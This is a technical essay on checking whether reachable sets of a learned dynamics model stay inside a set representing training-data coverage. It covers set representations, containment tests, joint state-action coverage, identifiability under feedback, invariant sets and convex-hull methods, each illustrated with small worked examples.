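# Representing training-data coverage as a set for reachability analysis of learned dynamics

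## Learned dynamics, reachable sets and the question of coverage

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states, whereas a simulation follows one trajectory at a time. Engineers use it to prove, for example, that a robot will not hit a wall. The proof applies to a model of the system, which is now often a function fitted to recorded data and reliable mainly near those data. Engineers therefore also need to check that the trajectories stay in the region the data cover. Reachability tools compare sets with sets, so this check requires representing the data as a set.

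The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant (positions, speeds, temperatures), and the action u is what the controller applies to it. The training data are samples (x_i, u_i, x_i') recorded from the running system, where x_i' is the state one time step later. The learned dynamics g is a function, often a neural network, trained so that g(x_i, u_i) is close to x_i'. The true dynamics f are known only at the samples. A controller π, often a second neural network, picks the action u = π(x), and g and π together form the closed loop x_{k+1} = g(x_k, π(x_k)).

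A learned model can fail badly away from its training samples. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) trained a model of a simulated quadrotor on nine million samples near hover, with all three orientation angles within 9 degrees of zero. They then planned flights between 100 random pairs of start and goal, using one planner that stayed close to the samples and a second that ignored them. With feedback control on, the largest deviation from the plan averaged 0.003 for the first planner and 10.59 for the second. Without feedback, the second planner's average was lower, at 4.289. The feedback law computes its corrections from the learned model, and Knuth and colleagues conclude that the model is highly inaccurate away from the data. The second planner also skipped a check that a correcting action exists, which may explain some of the gap between the two planners.

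### Propagating a set through a learned model

Let R_0 be the set of starting states and R_k the forward reachable set at step k. R_{k+1} then consists of g(x, π(x)) for every x in R_k. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) contrasts forward reachable sets with backward ones, which start from a target and work back to the states that lead there. Forward sets suit problems where the starting set is known and the main concern is the worst trajectory from it.

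Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that computing R_{k+1} exactly is generally intractable when g or π is a neural network. Tools therefore compute an outer approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true one, and start the next step from that. The approximation can be wider than the true set. For example, let g(x, u) = x + u and π(x) = −x/2, with x between 1 and 2. The next state is x/2, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. A crude tool bounds x and u separately, finds u between −1 and −0.5, and adds the two ranges to get the interval from 0 to 1.5. This interval is sound but three times as wide as the true one, because the separate bounds do not capture that a larger x always comes with a more negative u.

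Better tools keep more of this dependence. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN carries linear upper and lower bounds through the whole computation. If the bounds are too loose, it can split the starting box into smaller boxes and repeat the computation on each. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines such bounds with low-order polynomials and an interval for the remainder, and reports experiments on systems of up to 72 dimensions.

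All of this rigour concerns g. The propagation does not use the samples, and a neural network returns a number for any input, so a tool will propagate a set far outside the data without warning. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show what can go wrong, using a model that predicts the future of a simulated car from camera images. The car had to avoid two regions, and the training data never showed it entering one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped straight out again to a safe spot. A safety analysis built on such predictions comes out favourable because the predictions are wrong. Their model works on compressed images, but the same failure can occur in models that do not.

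### The shapes

A computer must represent a set with infinitely many points as a finite list of numbers. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) surveys the usual ways of doing this. Below, z is a point in d-dimensional space.

- A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces, and it has two descriptions. The half-space form lists linear inequalities, A z ≤ b: picture a room, with one inequality per wall. The vertex form lists corner points and takes their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them: picture a rubber band stretched around nails in a board.
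- A zonotope is a centre c plus all combinations of fixed vectors, the generators, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Picture a stick, then the area the stick sweeps when its midpoint slides along a second stick. Two generators in the plane give a parallelogram, a third can give a hexagon, and the shape always looks the same after half a turn.
- An ellipsoid is the set of z with (z − c)ᵀ Q (z − c) ≤ 1, for a centre c and a positive definite matrix Q: a ball, stretched and rotated.
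- A sublevel set contains every z at which some function μ(z) stays at or below a threshold. Picture a landscape flooded up to a given height. The water may form several lakes, and the lakes may have islands, which none of the shapes above can manage.

The hybrid zonotope sits between these. It is a zonotope with linear constraints on its coefficients, some of which are restricted to −1 or 1. Each choice of values for these restricted coefficients gives one convex set, possibly empty, so a single hybrid zonotope can describe a union of convex sets.

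The choice of shape matters early because storage requirements differ greatly. According to Althoff and colleagues, an ellipsoid in d dimensions takes d(d + 3)/2 numbers to store, a zonotope with p generators takes d(p + 1), a polytope with m inequalities takes m(d + 1), and a polytope with r vertices takes r·d. The quadrotor above has six state variables and six controls, so its combined state and action space has 12 dimensions. A box in that space takes 156 numbers as a zonotope with 12 generators, 312 as a polytope with 24 inequalities, and 49,152 as a polytope with 4,096 vertices.

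### What the test has to establish

At step k, the learned model receives a pair (x, π(x)) for each state x in R_k, and these pairs make up the state-action reachable set S_k. A coverage set C is built from the samples and contains the part of this joint space where the data are taken to support the model. The question is whether S_k lies wholly inside C at every step k where the model makes a prediction. If part of S_3 falls outside C, then R_4 depends on predictions without support, even if S_4 lies wholly inside C.

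Reachability theory already has a condition of this kind. In *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) store all transitions of a system over some domain of states and inputs as one set. Their formula for the next reachable set holds only if the current states and inputs lie inside that domain. The toolbox *zonoLAB* (2023) works under the same condition. Siefert and colleagues call the condition unrestrictive because modelled dynamics are often valid only over some region, which the user may specify as the domain. That is reasonable for a model derived from physics, but a model fitted to samples comes with no given region of validity, and the difficulty lies in constructing one.

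Passing the test does not guarantee that the model is accurate inside C, because bounding the error near the samples also requires an assumption about how quickly the error can change.

Three operations on sets are easy to confuse here. Membership means that a point z is in C, intersection means that at least one point is in both S_k and C, and containment means that every point in S_k is also in C. JuliaReach's *Operations on sets*, part of the manual for a software library of such shapes, documents the subset check and the disjointness check as separate functions. According to *Binary Functions on Sets*, the reference for the same library, the disjointness check can return a witness when two sets overlap. The witness is a single shared point, which is enough to prove that the sets intersect.

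An example with intervals, leaving the action aside, shows how little a shared point proves. Suppose the data cover states from 0 to 2 and the reachable set runs from 1.9 to 5. The two sets share the point 1.95, but 97% of the reachable set lies where there are no data. If the reachable set extended to 500, the intersection would be the same. Two true systems that behave identically between 0 and 2 but differently beyond 2 could also have produced the same samples, and therefore the same g, reachable set and overlap. One could follow the predictions past 2 while the other departs from them, so the overlap proves nothing about the part from 2 to 5.

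The confusion arises because people already have a disjointness check at hand. In ordinary safety verification, as Althoff and colleagues describe it, one shows that the reachable set does not intersect an unsafe set. The example wrongly replaces the unsafe set with the coverage set C and treats intersection as success. Containment can be stated as disjointness, since S_k lies inside C exactly when it is disjoint from the complement of C. But the complement of a bounded set is unbounded and has a hole in it, so no convex set can represent it. The computation needed to test containment directly depends on the shapes used for S_k and C.

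Testing points one by one does not replace checking containment either, because a thousand simulated states may all pass the membership test while the reachable set between them crosses a gap in the data.

### Which way it is safe to err

Suppose for now that the coverage set C is settled. The test checks whether Ŝ, a computed approximation of the state-action reachable set S, lies inside Ĉ, a computed approximation of C. For a pass to guarantee that S lies inside C, Ŝ must contain S and Ĉ must lie inside C. Any approximation error must therefore make Ŝ too large or Ĉ too small.

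If Ŝ is too large, the worst result is a false alarm. In the small case above, the next state truly lies between 0.5 and 1, but the crude tool returned the interval from 0 to 1.5. If the data support states from 0.4 to 3, the true set passes and the computed one fails. The excess tends to grow over time, because each step starts from the excess of the step before. Althoff and colleagues describe how tools that simplify the set at every step, to keep its description short, add further excess. A false alarm harms nobody, though, and a tighter computation may clear it.

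An error in Ĉ can instead make the test pass when it should fail. Suppose the reachable set runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and the data support only the states from 0 to 2, but the stored coverage set runs from 0 to 3. The test passes even though the system can reach states above 2, where the model has no support. A more precise reachability tool would not help, because the reachable set is already exact.

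The coverage set should not be enlarged when its true extent is uncertain, which runs against usual practice in reachability analysis. Siefert and colleagues prove that replacing any set in their formulas with a larger one yields a larger reachable set that is still valid, so enlarging is sound for everything that feeds into the reachable set. Althoff and colleagues note that, in practice, people compute outer approximations more often than inner ones.

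The most natural ways of turning samples into a set enclose them, and the resulting set can include regions with no data. Suppose the samples fill an L-shaped region of area 3, formed by removing one quarter of a square with sides of length 2. The smallest box around them has area 4. The convex hull has area 3.5, since it cuts across the notch. An ellipsoid around the samples is also convex, so it contains the whole hull and additional space. A trajectory that takes the short way across the notch can stay inside all three sets without a sample anywhere near it. Knuth and colleagues, for example, drew the training states for one of their experiments from an L-shaped region.

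In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) address the same problem in optimising chemical processes. Most earlier work in that field used boxes, which they accept for data from a sufficiently dense grid. The quadrotor samples, spread evenly over a box, would be such a case, but industrial process data usually do not fill a box. The convex hull, they write, cannot represent holes, gaps between clusters or inward-bending edges in the data, so staying inside it seems necessary for a valid prediction but not sufficient.

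I think it is fair to object that even "necessary" is slightly too strong, and this objection leads back to the earlier assumption that C is settled.

Arguably, a point need not even lie in the hull to be covered. A point just outside the hull may be closer to a sample than most points inside it are, and it is hard to see why the model should be trusted less there. Whether such a point counts as covered depends on what "covered" means, so C is not yet fully defined.

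### A convention with a parameter

A finite sample covers only the sampled points. Any larger coverage set depends on a rule for filling the space between them, and the data do not determine that rule. For example, suppose the samples are at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6, and a point counts as covered if it lies within a distance r of a sample. With r = 0.5, the coverage set has two pieces, from −0.5 to 2.5 and from 4.5 to 6.5. With r = 1.5, the gap closes and the set runs from −1.5 to 7.5. A different rule, the convex hull, gives the set from 0 to 6. A reachable set from 1 to 4 is not contained in the first coverage set, but it is contained in the other two. A claim of coverage can therefore be judged only if the rule and any parameters are stated.

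More elaborate constructions replace this choice with another. When the data contain holes or clusters, Schweidtmann and colleagues replace the hull with a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary from valid examples alone. The boundary depends on two parameters. One is tied to the share of samples the classifier may treat as outliers, and the other controls how intricate the boundary can get. They describe automatic selection of the second as challenging. Seo and colleagues put a threshold on the model's estimated uncertainty. A threshold that is too strict rejects familiar situations, and one that is too loose accepts unfamiliar ones, so they calibrate it on held-out trajectories, using a confidence level that the user picks.

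## Defining coverage over states and actions together

The interval examples so far have left out the action, but the coverage set must consist of state-action pairs (x, u). Checking the state and the action separately against their sampled ranges fails even with one state variable and one action variable.

If an engineer runs a system under the controller u = −0.5x, with states from −1 to 1, and adds a random disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 to every action, the sampled pairs fill a strip around the line u = −0.5x. The strip is 2 units long in x and 0.2 high in u, so its area is 0.4. The actions run from −0.6 to 0.6, so the product of the two ranges is a rectangle of area 2.4, and five sixths of it holds no data. The filled fraction shrinks as dimensions are added. Six independent copies of this system, with six states and six actions in total like the quadrotor, would fill 1/46,656 of their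 box.

The engineer now wants to verify a new controller, u = +0.5x. On states from −1 to 1 its actions lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so it passes both range checks. But at x = 1 it applies +0.5, while every sample near x = 1 has an action between −0.6 and −0.4. The two controllers' actions differ by |x|, so the new controller stays in the strip only where |x| is at most 0.1 and is outside the data for the other 90% of the states.

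Using separate ranges for the reachable set also causes errors. Suppose the engineer verifies u = −0.5x, the old controller that collected the data, but leaves out the disturbance. The state-action reachable set is then a line segment down the middle of the strip, so it should pass the containment test. A tool that bounds x and u separately returns a rectangle instead, and most of it lies outside the strip, so the test raises a false alarm.

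### Two models that fit the same samples

Suppose the engineer leaves out the random disturbance and the true system is x' = x + u. Every sample then lies on the line u = −0.5x, and every recorded next state equals 0.5x. The models g(x, u) = x + u and g(x, u) = 0.5x both fit these samples perfectly, even though the second ignores the action. Testing on held-out samples from the same runs does not reveal which model is correct, because both have zero error on those samples too.

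Under the new controller u = +0.5x, the first model predicts a next state of 1.5x and the second predicts 0.5x. A verifier that receives the second model computes reachable sets of [−1, 1], then [−0.5, 0.5], then [−0.25, 0.25], and certifies that the loop settles at zero. The real system, started at 0.1, passes 1 at the sixth step and keeps growing. The separate range checks pass at every step because the predicted states and actions shrink towards the middle of both ranges. A check against a joint coverage set that stays close to the line fails at step 0.

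These two models belong to an infinite family of models ax + bu with a − 0.5b = 0.5. Each fits the samples exactly and predicts (0.5 + b)x under the new controller. The samples don't constrain b, so the training method determines whether the new loop looks stable. Gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero coefficients, converges to the exact fit with the smallest coefficients, which here is 0.4x − 0.2u. This model has the wrong sign on the action and predicts 0.3x under the new controller, so the unstable loop looks even safer than before.

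### What identification theory adds

Control engineers had already met this problem in system identification, which estimates a model from recorded inputs and outputs. The recordings often come from a process whose controller must stay on for safety or production reasons. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) gives the general form of the ambiguity. If the data come from u = Kx, one can add any number γ to the action's coefficient and subtract γK from the state's coefficient without changing the fit. With K = −0.5 and γ = −1, this turns x + u into 0.5x. Knowing K does not resolve the ambiguity, but knowing one of the coefficients does. If physics fixes the state's coefficient at a = 1, the line data give b = 1 for the action's coefficient.

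Several methods avoid this problem by breaking the fixed relation between state and action. One is to add an outside signal to the input. To test whether the signal varies enough, one stacks m consecutive values into a vector, multiplies the vector by its own transpose, and averages over time. If the average tends to a positive definite matrix, the signal is persistently exciting of order m, which means roughly that no fixed weighted sum of m successive values stays at zero. A constant signal reaches only order 1, because the difference between successive values is always zero, whereas white noise reaches every finite order. Gustavsson and colleagues cite Åström and Bohlin's *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records* (1966) for this concept. They show that a linear system is identifiable under any feedback if every input receives its own persistently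 exciting signal, of any finite order, and there is a delay somewhere in the loop.

Another way is to switch controllers during the experiment. *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* (Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström, 1974) proves that switching between different linear controllers can always make the system as identifiable as it would be without feedback. The number of controllers needed depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, and two are enough when those numbers are equal. In the example, data under u = −0.5x give a − 0.5b = 0.5, and data under u = −0.3x give a − 0.3b = 0.7. Solving the two equations gives a = 1 and b = 1.

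A single controller can be enough if it has some memory. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a process with one input and one output under constant, noise-free linear feedback and no outside signal. Roughly, the controller must use enough past values relative to the model, and extra delay in the process helps. If the controller also reacts to the previous state, say u_k = −0.5x_k + 0.2x_{k−1}, the action is no longer a function of the current state alone, and random disturbances in the process spread the state-action pairs off the line.

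Persistent excitation makes it possible to determine the parameters of an assumed structure, but it does not guarantee coverage. The samples from the switching experiment lie on two lines that cross at the origin. These lines have no area, and the controller u = +0.5x is far from both except near the origin. The linear model is still correct everywhere, because the engineer assumed that the system is linear and needed the samples only to determine two parameters. A neural network fitted to the same samples could take any values away from those lines. The less certain the structure is, the more coverage is needed. For a system known to be linear, the joint containment test is stricter than necessary, since it would reject u = +0.5x even though a model from the switching experiment predicts its behavior perfectly.

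The gap is wider with several inputs. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* finds that an experimenter does not have to excite every reference signal (an outside command that enters the loop), and that a sufficiently complex controller can make outside excitation unnecessary. But for a model without an assumed structure, the samples still lie on a thin surface if an action never varies independently.

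The experimenter also can't tell afterwards from the recordings alone whether the experiment was good enough. Gustavsson and colleagues show that under constant, noise-free linear feedback, a family of systems produces the same relation between input and output. The experimenter has to know the system's true order beforehand, meaning how many past values matter.

### A state cannot be tested without its action

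Suppose the model predicts a next state of 0.8. The coverage set contains state-action pairs, so checking whether this state is covered also requires an action. At x = 0.8, the strip contains the actions from −0.5 to −0.3, so the state is covered exactly when the controller picks one of these. The test therefore has to pair each state x in R_{k+1} with its action π(x) before checking coverage.

The planner by Knuth and colleagues has no fixed controller and grows a tree of reachable states by trying random actions. When it tries an action u at a state x, it can immediately check that (x, u) lies in the trusted domain, the region near the samples where they bound the model's error. The resulting state x' = g(x, u) has no action yet, so the planner applies what they call an optimistic check, which requires only that some action û exists for which (x', û) would lie in the domain. The planner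 searches the sampled states, ignoring their actions, for one close enough to x'. If it finds one, it can use that sample's action as û, since (x', û) is then exactly as far from the sample as x' is from the sampled state. When the tree later grows from x', the planner checks x' paired with the action it actually tries.

The optimistic check, which passes a state if the coverage set contains any action for it, does little harm in planning, because a planner that later finds no suitable action can abandon the branch and search elsewhere. It is less suitable for verification, where the controller under test has already chosen its action. Every state from −1 to 1 passes the optimistic check against the strip, so u = +0.5x would pass at all of these states, whether or not the actions it chooses are covered. A failed check is still useful. If R_{k+1} contains a state for which the coverage set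 has no action, no controller could make that state acceptable, so the verifier does not need to compute the actions.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, consider a robot that follows a planned sequence of states and actions. When the robot drifts from the plan, the tracking controller adds a correction to the planned action. Even if the plan stays close to the training data, a large correction can push the total action far from any action in the data, where the model may be badly wrong. They therefore bound the drift in the state and the size of the correction. If the model is trusted within a radius r of each training sample, the distance from each planned state-action pair to some sample must be at most r minus the two bounds. With r = 0.5, a drift of up to 0.1 and a correction of up to 0.3, the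 planned pair must lie within 0.1 of a sample.

Chou and colleagues also project the trusted domain onto the states alone to bound functions that depend only on the state, such as the metric they use to measure the distance between trajectories. The projection loses nothing for these functions. They keep the joint space of states and actions for the model's error, which also depends on the action.

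### Steps that force a later exit

A state-action pair can lie well inside the training data and still lead to a state from which every available action takes the system outside the data. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Lyapunov Density Models*. They call a pair in-distribution if the training data has probability density of at least some level c there. A set G of pairs is state-action control-invariant if, from every pair (x_0, u_0) in G, some sequence of later actions u_1, u_2, … keeps every later pair in G. If G also lies inside the in-distribution region, the system can stay in-distribution forever from any pair in G.

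Their example is a small game on a number line, which they construct for any planning horizon. The player starts at 0, each action is a whole number added to the position, and larger actions earn more reward. For a horizon of three steps, the data contain the action −1 at positions 0, −1 and −2, the action 0 at position −3, and the action +1 at positions 0, 1 and 2. Each of these seven pairs has probability 1/8. The remaining 1/8 belongs to position 3, where the recorded player chose actions at random, and is spread evenly over, say, 100 different actions.

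A planner that looks three steps ahead and requires a probability of at least 1/8 at each step will go right, because the reward is higher there and all three pairs qualify. It then reaches position 3, where no action has a probability above 1/800. It cannot turn back before then, because the data contain only the action +1 at positions 1 and 2. Going left, the player can reach −3 and stay there indefinitely while meeting the 1/8 threshold. The pairs (0, +1) and (0, −1) are equally common in the data, but only the second belongs to an invariant set at that level. Looking four steps ahead would reveal the problem, but Kang and colleagues can build a longer version of the game to defeat any fixed horizon. The planner has the exact dynamics and data distribution throughout, so better learning would not help.

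The strip can have the same defect, depending on the dynamics. For x' = x + u, a pair in the strip leads to 0.5x plus at most 0.1 in either direction, so the next state is never beyond 0.6 and the whole strip is invariant. If the true system is instead x' = 2x + u and the samples fill the same strip, perhaps because the system was restarted many times, the next state is 1.5x plus at most 0.1 in either direction. From x = 0.2, the best covered action returns the state to 0.2. From x = 0.3, even the best covered actions take the state to 0.35, then 0.425, and past 1 at the sixth step. The largest invariant set consists of the pairs in the strip whose next state lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Its area is about 0.053, some 13% of the strip. Because the samples cover the same strip in both cases, no method that uses only the sampled pairs (x, u), without the next states, could distinguish the two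 systems.

To find the largest invariant set, Kang and colleagues give every pair a score:

G(x_0, u_0) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(x_t, u_t),

where P is the data density. The score records the sparsest data that the system must pass through if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. All pairs with a score of at most −log c form the largest invariant set at level c. One can compute it by starting from −log P and repeatedly replacing each pair's value with the larger of its own value and the best value available at the next state. For a system with two states and one action, on a grid of 201 by 201 by 101 points, this took them about a minute on a laptop.

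They ran this on a linear system that spirals outwards without control, using samples that formed a doughnut shape. When the system started inside the invariant set, the best policy kept it circling within the doughnut. When it started among the data but outside the invariant set, it left the data under the same policy, and no policy could have prevented this.

The definition requires only that suitable actions exist, but a verifier must check the actions that π actually takes. If the containment test passes at every step of the horizon, it rules out forced exits within that horizon, so a finite-horizon proof does not need an invariant set. The test does not cover steps beyond the horizon. To extend the result to all time, it is enough to find an invariant set G that contains (x, π(x)) for every state x that appears in some pair in G. The loop then never leaves G if it starts there and the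 model is exact on G. With a learned model, the next state is uncertain by the size of the model's error, so G needs a margin to absorb that error.

### Putting states and actions on one scale

A joint state-action space can combine coordinates in metres, radians and newtons, so any construction based on distance depends on the units. Suppose one sample differs from a query by 0.1 metres in position and another by 3 degrees in angle. The second sample is nearer if angles are measured in radians, since 3 degrees is about 0.052 radians, but the first is nearer if they are measured in degrees. Changing the units therefore changes which points lie within a ball of fixed radius around a sample, though it doesn't change which points lie in the convex hull of the samples.

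Knuth and colleagues use a single unweighted distance over states and controls. In their quadrotor data, the positions and controls run from −1 to 1, while the angles run from −0.157 to 0.157 radians. Their trusted domain extends more than 0.134 from each sample it is built on. That distance is small compared with the range of positions, but as an angle it is 7.7 degrees, nearly as far as the samples reach from level flight. Chou and colleagues subtract a bound on the state's drift and a bound on the control's correction from the same radius, which also assumes that one unit of each matters about equally.

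Both methods bound the model's error by multiplying the distance to a sample by an estimated constant, the largest rate at which the error changes. They estimate this constant in the same units as the distance, so their guarantees still hold under poor scaling, but the bound becomes loose. Suppose the error changes by up to 0.1 per unit of x and by up to 10 per unit of u. The joint constant is then about 10, so the bound allows for an error increase of 5 over a step of 0.5 in x alone, where the true increase is at most 0.05. If the engineer records u in hundredths of the old unit, both rates become 0.1, the joint constant falls to 0.14, and the increase allowed for the same step falls to 0.07.

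The obvious default is to divide each axis by its sampled range. This removes the dependence on units, but it gives wide and narrow ranges equal weight even if the model is more sensitive to one of them. Scaling each axis by how fast the error changes along it is better founded, but those rates must be estimated, and the estimates may be poor in directions where the samples hardly vary.

Rescaling the axes individually leaves the strip diagonal, but a change of coordinates can straighten it. If the engineer knows the controller that collected the data, they can write the action as a deviation from it, v = u + 0.5x. The strip then becomes a rectangle with x from −1 to 1 and v from −0.1 to 0.1, so separate ranges for x and v can describe it. The new controller u = +0.5x gives v = x, which is outside the range for v when |x| exceeds 0.1. Some shapes that can be fitted to samples, such as ellipsoids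 and zonotopes, can follow a diagonal strip even if the controller is unknown.

### Varying the actions during collection

It is easiest to fix a thin strip before collecting the data. Adding a disturbance of up to w to u = −0.5x covers every controller u = kx with k within w of −0.5, for all states from −1 to 1. With w = 0.1, this covers gains from −0.6 to −0.4. Covering u = +0.5x would require w = 1, and the disturbance could then move the state from 1 to 1.5, outside the range that the data should cover. Applying the new controller's action for single steps, and returning to the old controller in between, may be gentler. From x = 0.6, one such step leads to 0.9, which is still within range, and yields the kind of state-action pair that the later test needs.

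The spread also affects how accurately the model estimates the action's effect. In linear regression, the variance of the estimated action coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance of the part of the action that the state does not explain. That part has a variance of 0.0033 when it is a uniform disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, and 0.12 when actions are drawn uniformly from −0.6 to 0.6, independently of the state. The strip therefore needs 36 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

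Gustavsson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for experiments in which the output variance is limited. The engineer should first reduce the variance as far as possible with feedback, then add a perturbation such as white noise until the output reaches its permitted variance. For x' = x + u plus noise, the feedback that reduces the variance most is u = −x, so the samples form a band around that line, about as thick as the perturbation. This is a good experiment for estimating two coefficients, but it covers only that band.

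Drawing actions independently of the state does not always solve the problem either. Kang and colleagues compare two datasets for their outward-spiralling system. In one, the actions scatter around zero regardless of the state. In the other, they scatter around the actions of a stabilising controller. At a high density level, the first dataset has only a very small invariant set, because its common actions are too weak to keep the system in the dense region. The second dataset's invariant set covers most of its dense region. Random actions are useful for testing many controllers over a few steps, but keeping the system near the data for longer requires dense data around the actions that keep it there.

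### Models that take several past steps

Sensors often do not measure the whole state. A camera, for example, gives position but not speed. The usual remedy is to feed the model the last h measurements and actions. The state is then this recent history, so coverage has to hold for histories. With n measurements and m actions per step, the joint space has h(n + m) dimensions. For the quadrotor, using three steps raises the number of dimensions from 12 to 36.

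The states in a history are strongly correlated, so histories also lie in a strip. Under u = −0.5x, the true closed loop halves the state at each step, so a state of 1 is always followed by 0.5. A tool that keeps separate ranges for the previous and current states includes histories that never occur, such as 1 followed by −0.5, and these can cause false alarms. The reachable set therefore has to contain whole histories, starting with a set of possible histories at step 0.

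Giving the model a longer memory also makes its coefficients ambiguous again. Data from the controller u_k = −0.5x_k + 0.2x_{k−1} was enough to identify a model that uses only the current state and action. If the model also uses the previous state and action, u_k is again an exact linear combination of two other inputs, x_k and x_{k−1}, so different coefficients fit the data equally well. A dataset can therefore be adequate for a one-step model of a system but inadequate for a two-step model of the same system.

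If even the history does not determine the underlying state, the same recorded inputs can precede different outcomes. Kang and colleagues extend their guarantee to such partial observations, but with an additional error term for how much the observation can vary while the underlying state stays the same.

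## Convex hulls of the samples

The convex hull is a natural first choice of coverage set because it has no parameters to set. Let z_1, …, z_N be the samples, each a state-action pair (or a history, if the model takes several past steps) written as one point in d dimensions. The hull consists of all weighted averages of the samples, so a point z lies in it exactly when there are weights λ_i with

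λ_1 z_1 + … + λ_N z_N = z, λ_1 + … + λ_N = 1, and λ_i ≥ 0 for every i.

Finding such weights, or showing that none exist, means solving a linear program with N unknowns and d + 1 equations. If weights exist, some choice of them is nonzero for at most d + 1 samples, which is 13 for the quadrotor.

If the samples in the strip around u = −0.5x include its corners (−1, 0.6), (−1, 0.4), (1, −0.4) and (1, −0.6), their hull contains the point (0.5, −0.25), with a weight of 0.125 on each left corner and 0.375 on each right corner. The hull does not contain (0.5, 0.25), which the new controller u = +0.5x would produce. Every sample satisfies 0.5x + u ≤ 0.1, so every weighted average does too, but this point has 0.5x + u = 0.5. For any point outside the hull, some linear inequality holds at every sample and fails at that point, and a solver can return the inequality as proof that the point is outside.

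The hull matches this strip exactly because the strip is convex, whereas the box around it was mostly empty.

### Vertices or facets

The linear program uses the hull in vertex form. Membership is easier to test in half-space form, which only requires checking each inequality in A z ≤ b. But there is one inequality per facet (flat face), and a hull can have far more facets than there are points. A hull of 100 points has at most 100 edges in the plane and at most 196 facets in three dimensions. In 12 dimensions, McMullen's upper bound theorem gives a maximum of 866 million. For a fixed dimension d, the maximum grows with the number of points N like N^⌊d/2⌋. Random samples usually give far fewer facets than the maximum, but the number still rises steeply with dimension.

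A box in 12 dimensions has the opposite imbalance, with far more vertices than facets. The samples give the vertex form directly, but the half-space form has to be computed. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) uses the convex-combination weights directly and never computes the facets. It uses learned models to optimise decisions, such as what to put in a food-aid basket, and uses the hull to keep those decisions near the data. In reachability analysis, however, checking whether a reachable set lies inside a hull in vertex form is computationally hard for some shapes of set.

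### Using only a few of the samples

The vertex form needs one weight per sample, so solving it becomes slow for large datasets. In a test by Maragno and colleagues with a linear model and 121,589 sample baskets of 25 foods each, adding the hull raised the time to solve one problem from 0.003 to 1.8 seconds. They therefore propose column generation, which starts with a small subset of the samples and adds others only when they can improve the solution.

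A membership test for a point z can work with a subset of the samples z_i. It finds the point p in the subset's hull nearest to z by minimising the squared distance, then computes a·z_i for every sample, where a = z − p. If any sample has a·z_i > a·p, the test adds the one with the largest value to the subset and repeats. Otherwise, p is also the nearest point in the hull of all the samples. In that case, z is inside the hull if p = z, and if not, a gives the separating inequality a·z_i ≤ a·p < a·z for every i.

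Suppose the samples fill the unit square, including its corners, and the query is (0.8, 0.6). The test starts with the samples (0, 0) and (1, 0). The point nearest the query on the segment between them is (0.8, 0), so a points straight up. The corners (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally far in that direction. Adding (1, 1) gives a triangle that contains the query, so the test ends with three samples, even if the dataset has many thousands.

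Each round still goes through the whole dataset, but only to compute products, and the optimisation itself stays small. Maragno and colleagues prove that the sample with the best score in each round is a vertex of the full hull, so the method never selects an interior sample. In their experiments, with 5 to 20 dimensions and 500 to 500,000 samples, the solution time hardly depended on the number of samples. The method applies to convex problems, and has to be combined with a branch-and-bound search if the problem also has integer variables.

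### Regions without data

Even when membership is easy to test, a convex hull fills in notches, holes and gaps between clusters in the data. Schweidtmann and colleagues measured the prediction error this can cause. They trained small neural networks on samples of a known function of two variables, then searched the hull for the point with the lowest prediction. For banana-shaped data, the search ended in the hollow of the banana, where the network predicted −5.2 and was wrong by 8.52. When they restricted the search to a boundary fitted more closely to the data, the error was 0.11. An optimiser is more likely than a typical trajectory to reach such a point because it searches for extreme predictions. But verification must cover every point of the reachable set, including any in the hollow, where predictions can be just as wrong.

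The hull can also be a poor fit when the data fill a convex region, because it has to include every sample. In the same experiments, the samples in one dataset filled a box with some noise at its edges, and the error at the chosen point was still 2.14. A single faulty recording can distort the hull more. If the samples fill a unit square and one outlier lies 10 units straight out from the middle of a side, the hull gains a triangle of area 5 and becomes six times as large.

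Schweidtmann and colleagues look for holes and clusters in the samples before deciding whether to use a hull. Their method, persistent homology, grows balls around the samples and records the radii at which separate pieces merge and at which rings form and fill in. A ring or separate piece that persists over a wide range of radii indicates a real hole or cluster. They applied the method to industrial data from a sulfur recovery unit. The data had 20 dimensions (five measured flows at four points in time), and they found several persistent holes and a separate cluster. The method does not detect notches, and its output for the banana looked much like its output for an oval. Finding no holes or clusters therefore does not show that the hull is adequate.

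### One hull per cluster

Maragno and colleagues handle gaps by clustering the samples and taking the union of the clusters' hulls. In the linear program, the weights in cluster k must sum to a binary variable u_k, and exactly one u_k must be 1. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program. For a single point, one can instead solve a separate linear program for each cluster, in parallel. With 50 clusters, this reduced the solution time in the food-aid problem by 89%, and the best basket was on average less than 0.25% worse than with a single hull.

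Taking a separate hull for each cluster can exclude notches as well as gaps. If k-means clustering cuts the L-shaped region from its inner corner to the outer corner of the bend, it produces two trapezoids of area 1.5. Both are convex, so their hulls have a total area of 3, the same as the region itself, compared with 3.5 for the single hull.

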